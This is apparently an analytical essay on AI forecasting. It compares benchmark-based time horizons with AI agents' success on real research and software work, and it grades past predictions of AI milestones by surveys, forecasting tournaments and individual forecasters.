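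OpenAI's "research intern" milestone shows how much the definition of success matters. In September, the company announced that it had reached its goal of building this automated system, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both statements can be true because the milestone allows human help. In the six months covered by the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

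### Naam's case that the gap is widening

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

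Time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. The original *AI 2027* scenario's estimate was more than 100 times too high. Naam adds that between June and October the 80% task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

Part of this gap comes from whose times are used for comparison. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for specialists who know its systems, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies.

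Whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they completed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

We can compare other success rates by fitting the kind of curve that METR uses for time horizons. For the table, we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a log scale, and fit one curve for each month. The last column extends each trend to a month of work.

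| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time | Date for month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 3.1 months | September 2027 |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | May 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

At the recent benchmark doubling times of 3.6 to 4.3 months, task lengths would have grown 3.1- to 3.9-fold over the same seven months. On real work, they grew faster than that at 23% success (4.9-fold), somewhat slower at 50% (2.6-fold) and much slower at 80% (1.3-fold). Naam is therefore right about the threshold he chose, but the gap narrowed at 23%.

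The bottom row is too sensitive to small changes in the data to use as a forecast. It extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the shorter group. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% task length would have been 24 minutes and the forecast date 2032 instead of 2041. The 16 minutes in the table matches Naam's figure, but his includes an upward adjustment, so the match is partly luck.

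Impossible requests also reduce the measured task length most at high success rates. Suppose 10% of the tasks were too vague or too broken for anyone to complete. Without them, the 80% task length in October would be 26 minutes, 1.7 times its March value. METR usually tests its tasks on people first, so a benchmark contains fewer impossible requests than a working day does. Failures on these requests are a problem for the user, but they don't reflect a limit on the AI system's ability.

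### Which success rate matters

An agent with a low success rate can still be useful when its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. If it completes 35% of six-hour tasks, handing one over saves 2.1 hours of human work on average, which is worthwhile if writing the instructions and checking the result takes less time than that. Checking takes longer when the errors are subtle, and one hidden mistake in a payment system could cost more than all the saved time is worth. For work like this, a forecaster should require 80% success or much more.

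OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful at their present success rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 surveyed would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But these are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and METR's experiments show that opinions about AI's usefulness can be far from measured results.

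### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for several years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (Davison, *Does AI really make coding faster?*). Most chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on METR's own tests, meaning it could complete about half of the self-contained tasks that take people that long. A model could therefore do this well on tests and still slow down experts working on code they knew well.

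METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

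Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the trial probably missed much of the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

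Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time, because they often worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing people and tasks. Using assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. Even 20% is small compared with the change in test results, where the measured time horizon grew about sevenfold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

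The trial results cannot be converted directly into a delay between success on tests and success in real work, because saving time on a task is different from completing it alone. They do show that it would have been premature in early 2025 to forecast from test scores that these developers would work faster with the tools. By the time the tools had improved, the experiment could no longer measure the gain well enough to show when the change happened. METR planned to try shorter, more intensive experiments and others in which it would choose the tasks itself.

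### How much delay to add

One way to estimate the delay is to count the doublings needed to close the gap between tests and work. Naam's 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 18 to 22 months at the recent benchmark pace and nearly three years at METR's older rate of one every seven months. If a factor of ten comes from comparing generalists with specialists, the remaining 3.3-fold gap takes only six or seven months at the recent pace. This method assumes the gap stays the same size.

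Another way is to compare forecast dates for the same milestone, month-long tasks at 50% success. OpenAI's record points to May 2029. METR's central estimate, starting from Claude Opus 4.6, gives March 2027 at the fast rate and April 2028 at the slow one. These dates are 13 to 26 months earlier than the one from OpenAI's record.

For software and AI research in which a person checks the results, a forecaster should therefore add about one to two years to a benchmark date, though a gap of six months would not be surprising. These figures are rough judgements, not a confidence interval. The second estimate relies on two months of data from one company. That company changed its method during the year, and its researchers chose which tasks to delegate.

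If the work has to succeed 80% of the time without help, the delay could range from a year and a half, if the gap stops growing, to more than a decade, if the trend from March to October continues. We can't narrow that range from the record, so the forecast should be late and very wide. Self-driving cars took years to get from impressive demonstrations to a paid service for much the same reason.

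Forecasts need little or no extra delay between success on tests and success on real work when the work has its own reliable automatic check, because such work resembles the tests. For work that depends mainly on judgement, there is no basis yet for choosing the length of the delay. When METR's staff find none of the AI-designed tests useful, a forecaster has only a run of zeros, which shows no trend to extrapolate.

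Forecasts of milestones defined by economic effects must also allow time for adoption. Malo and colleagues find that purchased software's share of American investment has grown, though it should have fallen if companies were already using agents to replace the software they buy. In a 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody has measured how much spending that displaced, or whether the resulting tools work reliably.

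## How past forecasts of AI milestones turned out

Over the past decade, researchers have collected thousands of dated predictions about AI, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Their predictions about changes in jobs, public opinion or physical technology were more often too early.

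### Benchmark forecasts for 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, offered prizes to professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, they expected 57% and the best system scored 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was a little faster than forecast in understanding video, but slower in recognising images altered to fool the system.

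A trend line would not have helped to forecast scores on MATH. The test was only months old, and its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms, as Planned Obsolescence recounts.

The miss was so large partly by chance, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had been announced a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then, and a model reached 50.3% four years earlier.

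Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he built from a list of possible improvements. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that both results fell near the middle of his ranges. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

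### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The participants worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of its 172 questions whose outcomes are known. On four of them, AI did much better than the participants expected:

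| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result came years before most participants expected it. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. If the cost of the largest run had grown from its 2023 level at the rate Crox used, it would have passed $180 million by early 2025.

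The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not cautious about all new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what experts had. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

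The superforecasters' long-range answers were inconsistent. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that about 26% of them gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the answers in 2023 and found that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Their median date for AI writing a high-school history essay was 2023, the year Alexander judged that it happened. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in language and more slowly in games and robotics.

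Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for some things AI had already done, including playing poker well enough to win the World Series, a level AI had reached in 2019.

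Alexander suspects that researchers choose a number of years that conveys how hard a task sounds. If so, someone who says "six years" in 2016 will say it again in 2022. Between the two surveys, the median date moved three years later, half the six-year shift this explanation predicts. The forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question asked about every occupation.

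The 2016 forecasts got a good grade partly because they were graded early, in 2023, when a forecast for the 2060s could look badly wrong only if AI had already reached the milestone. The researchers in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and those in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI had done so by 2026, so the 2016 forecast was 40 years too late.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

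Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would progress over the year in a survey by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
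| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the earlier groups. They were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 predicted the scores no better than those who expected it later, so accuracy about next year's scores is little help in deciding which group is right about 2030.

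The 20-point miss on Cybench seems to have had two causes. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in scores, and others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, which would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey supplied an old figure. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, not the $4.7 billion given in the survey. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point. The old figure accounts for roughly half of the miss on a log scale, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected.

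### Trend lines against expert judgement

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude extrapolations. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. This is weak evidence about AI, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that assumed no change would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

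METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters.

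Extending the record at METR's original doubling time of seven months also gives 3.4 hours. The 4.3-month doubling time METR had measured since 2023 gives 5.8 hours. By May, before the survey closed, METR had reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to the panel's forecast for December and somewhat less than Naam's estimate of 4 hours.

Experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, while superforecasters gave 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond the Mythos result, or about six months at the faster rate and ten months at the slower one. Reaching it as late as 2030 would require progress to slow sharply almost at once. Few of the experts had seen the Mythos result, but even going from their own forecast of 3.4 hours to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of more than two years after 2026.

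Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, made a similar forecast on 14 January 2026. At the time, the longest 50% time horizon of any model was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she now guessed more than 100 hours for the end of the year.

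Her January forecast may turn out better than the revision. Todd's conversion from the Epoch index put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours in late 2026, which is inside her original range and far below 100 hours. The 4.3-month rate, which METR published the same month as her forecast, would have given about 40 hours. METR can barely measure horizons this long, so nobody can say how accurate these figures are.

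In both cases, the forecasters predicted slower progress than the recent trend suggested. Experts gained little by adjusting their forecasts towards the long-run average. But in January 2026 the faster trend was only about two years old, so relying on it was risky.

### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd graded his own forecasts alongside those of other groups. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He had made several of his predictions as a member of the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025:

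| Measure | Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025, possibly on track |
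| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | possibly too high |

The 94% score is partly due to Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems, but AI had already passed 32% on the uncorrected version in 2025. Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did on both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was further off.

His main explanation is that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration, and he mistook small gains at low scores for little progress, which he could have avoided by using log-odds. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected for the uncertain trend and the low scores, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

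When two trends point to different dates, forecasting a date in between is a sensible way to reduce the largest possible error, but the forecast will be wrong if either trend continues. Reporting both dates, with a probability for each trend, gives readers more information.

AI companies' revenue beat even aggressive forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July. The *AI 2027* scenario projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts overall.

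Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Nearly everyone agreed with him, so this correct forecast is little help in judging which forecasting methods are good.

### The mathematics forecasts

The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this rank was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) also gave forecasts, as did the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's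 *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Forecasters | When AI would solve such a problem, or help to |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | median about 2054 |
| 17 people on Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | median December 2035 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, early 2025 | perhaps a year and a half away |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
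| Mayland, 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |

OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct the next day. The researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late, and Hassabis's forecast was a few months too early.

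Nobody could have used test scores to predict when AI would solve a famous open problem, because nobody knew what score would correspond to that. Todd says his estimate was low because he did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so quickly and thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Mayland considered the benchmarks but was unsure how relevant they were. He noted that the Millennium problems had been open for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved only one. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, although he had to judge whether it was hyperbole and how much weight to give it.

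Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was also among the few who foresaw such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Hassabis and Schmidt came closer on this question than the surveys did.

Some of the low probabilities will still earn good scores, because the forecasters were predicting when specific conditions would be met, not when the first correct proof would appear. The LEAP question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland gave 2027 a 2% probability for that reason. A proof from late 2026 cannot meet the condition before late 2028, so his forecast was an excellent answer to the question, even though AI reached the milestone in 2026. Metaculus instead required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal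 to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so his proof may not qualify.

### Dates that passed without the milestone

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. Hinton was extrapolating from AI's rapid progress at recognising images, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

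The ledger also includes forecasts by company leaders that did not come true on time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Of the five forecasts listed as settled in the ledger by September 2026, only the forecast of gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad came true.

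Todd views company leaders' forecasts more favorably. He found that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is compatible with the ledger's low success rate, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true nine months late as a miss, just like one that is wrong by decades. A date that is slightly too early may be more useful for planning than one that is 28 years too late.

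### Selection, overconfidence and luck

How cautious forecasters look depends partly on what they are asked to forecast. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament in 2023, when 69 of its 111 questions about AI had clear outcomes. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and would have looked much too cautious if every question had been about benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that are hardly used for AI, so errors on them are weak evidence about AI progress.

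The ledger has the opposite problem because it tracks the "loudest" public predictions, and people rarely get attention for modest ones. Grading long-range forecasts after only a few years also skews the results, because the events that came surprisingly early are already visible, while many that will come late are not yet overdue.

Forecasters of all kinds have been too sure of themselves. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the answer. He found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought language models would never be useful (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). This problem can be detected before anyone knows the answers, because when ranges barely overlap, 90% of them can't be right. For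 example, at most half of the readers' ranges for how AI would rank in a programming contest can contain the actual rank.

One period of fast progress is limited evidence for any forecasting method. The benchmarks in these exercises mostly measure the same few AI systems, so one unexpectedly good model raises many scores at once. If scores exceed ten forecasts, that may reflect little more than one surprise. The researcher surveys looked accurate in 2016 but poor six years later, though the questions were the same.

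Individual forecasters have also changed direction quickly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved the expected date of fully automated AI research later because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported a shift toward earlier dates after several new models in a row exceeded expectations.

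The success of the recent, faster trend from 2024 to 2026 is a good reason to take it seriously for the next year or two, but it does not show that the latest rate is always the best guide. Extrapolating from the latest rate would have made forecasts for the Human Genome Project, and later for the cost of sequencing a genome, too optimistic.

Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with records of which kinds of forecaster do best. Such tournaments would show sooner whether a trend had changed. They may be less informative about distant dates, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risk. The next large group of questions from the institute's 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will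 have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.
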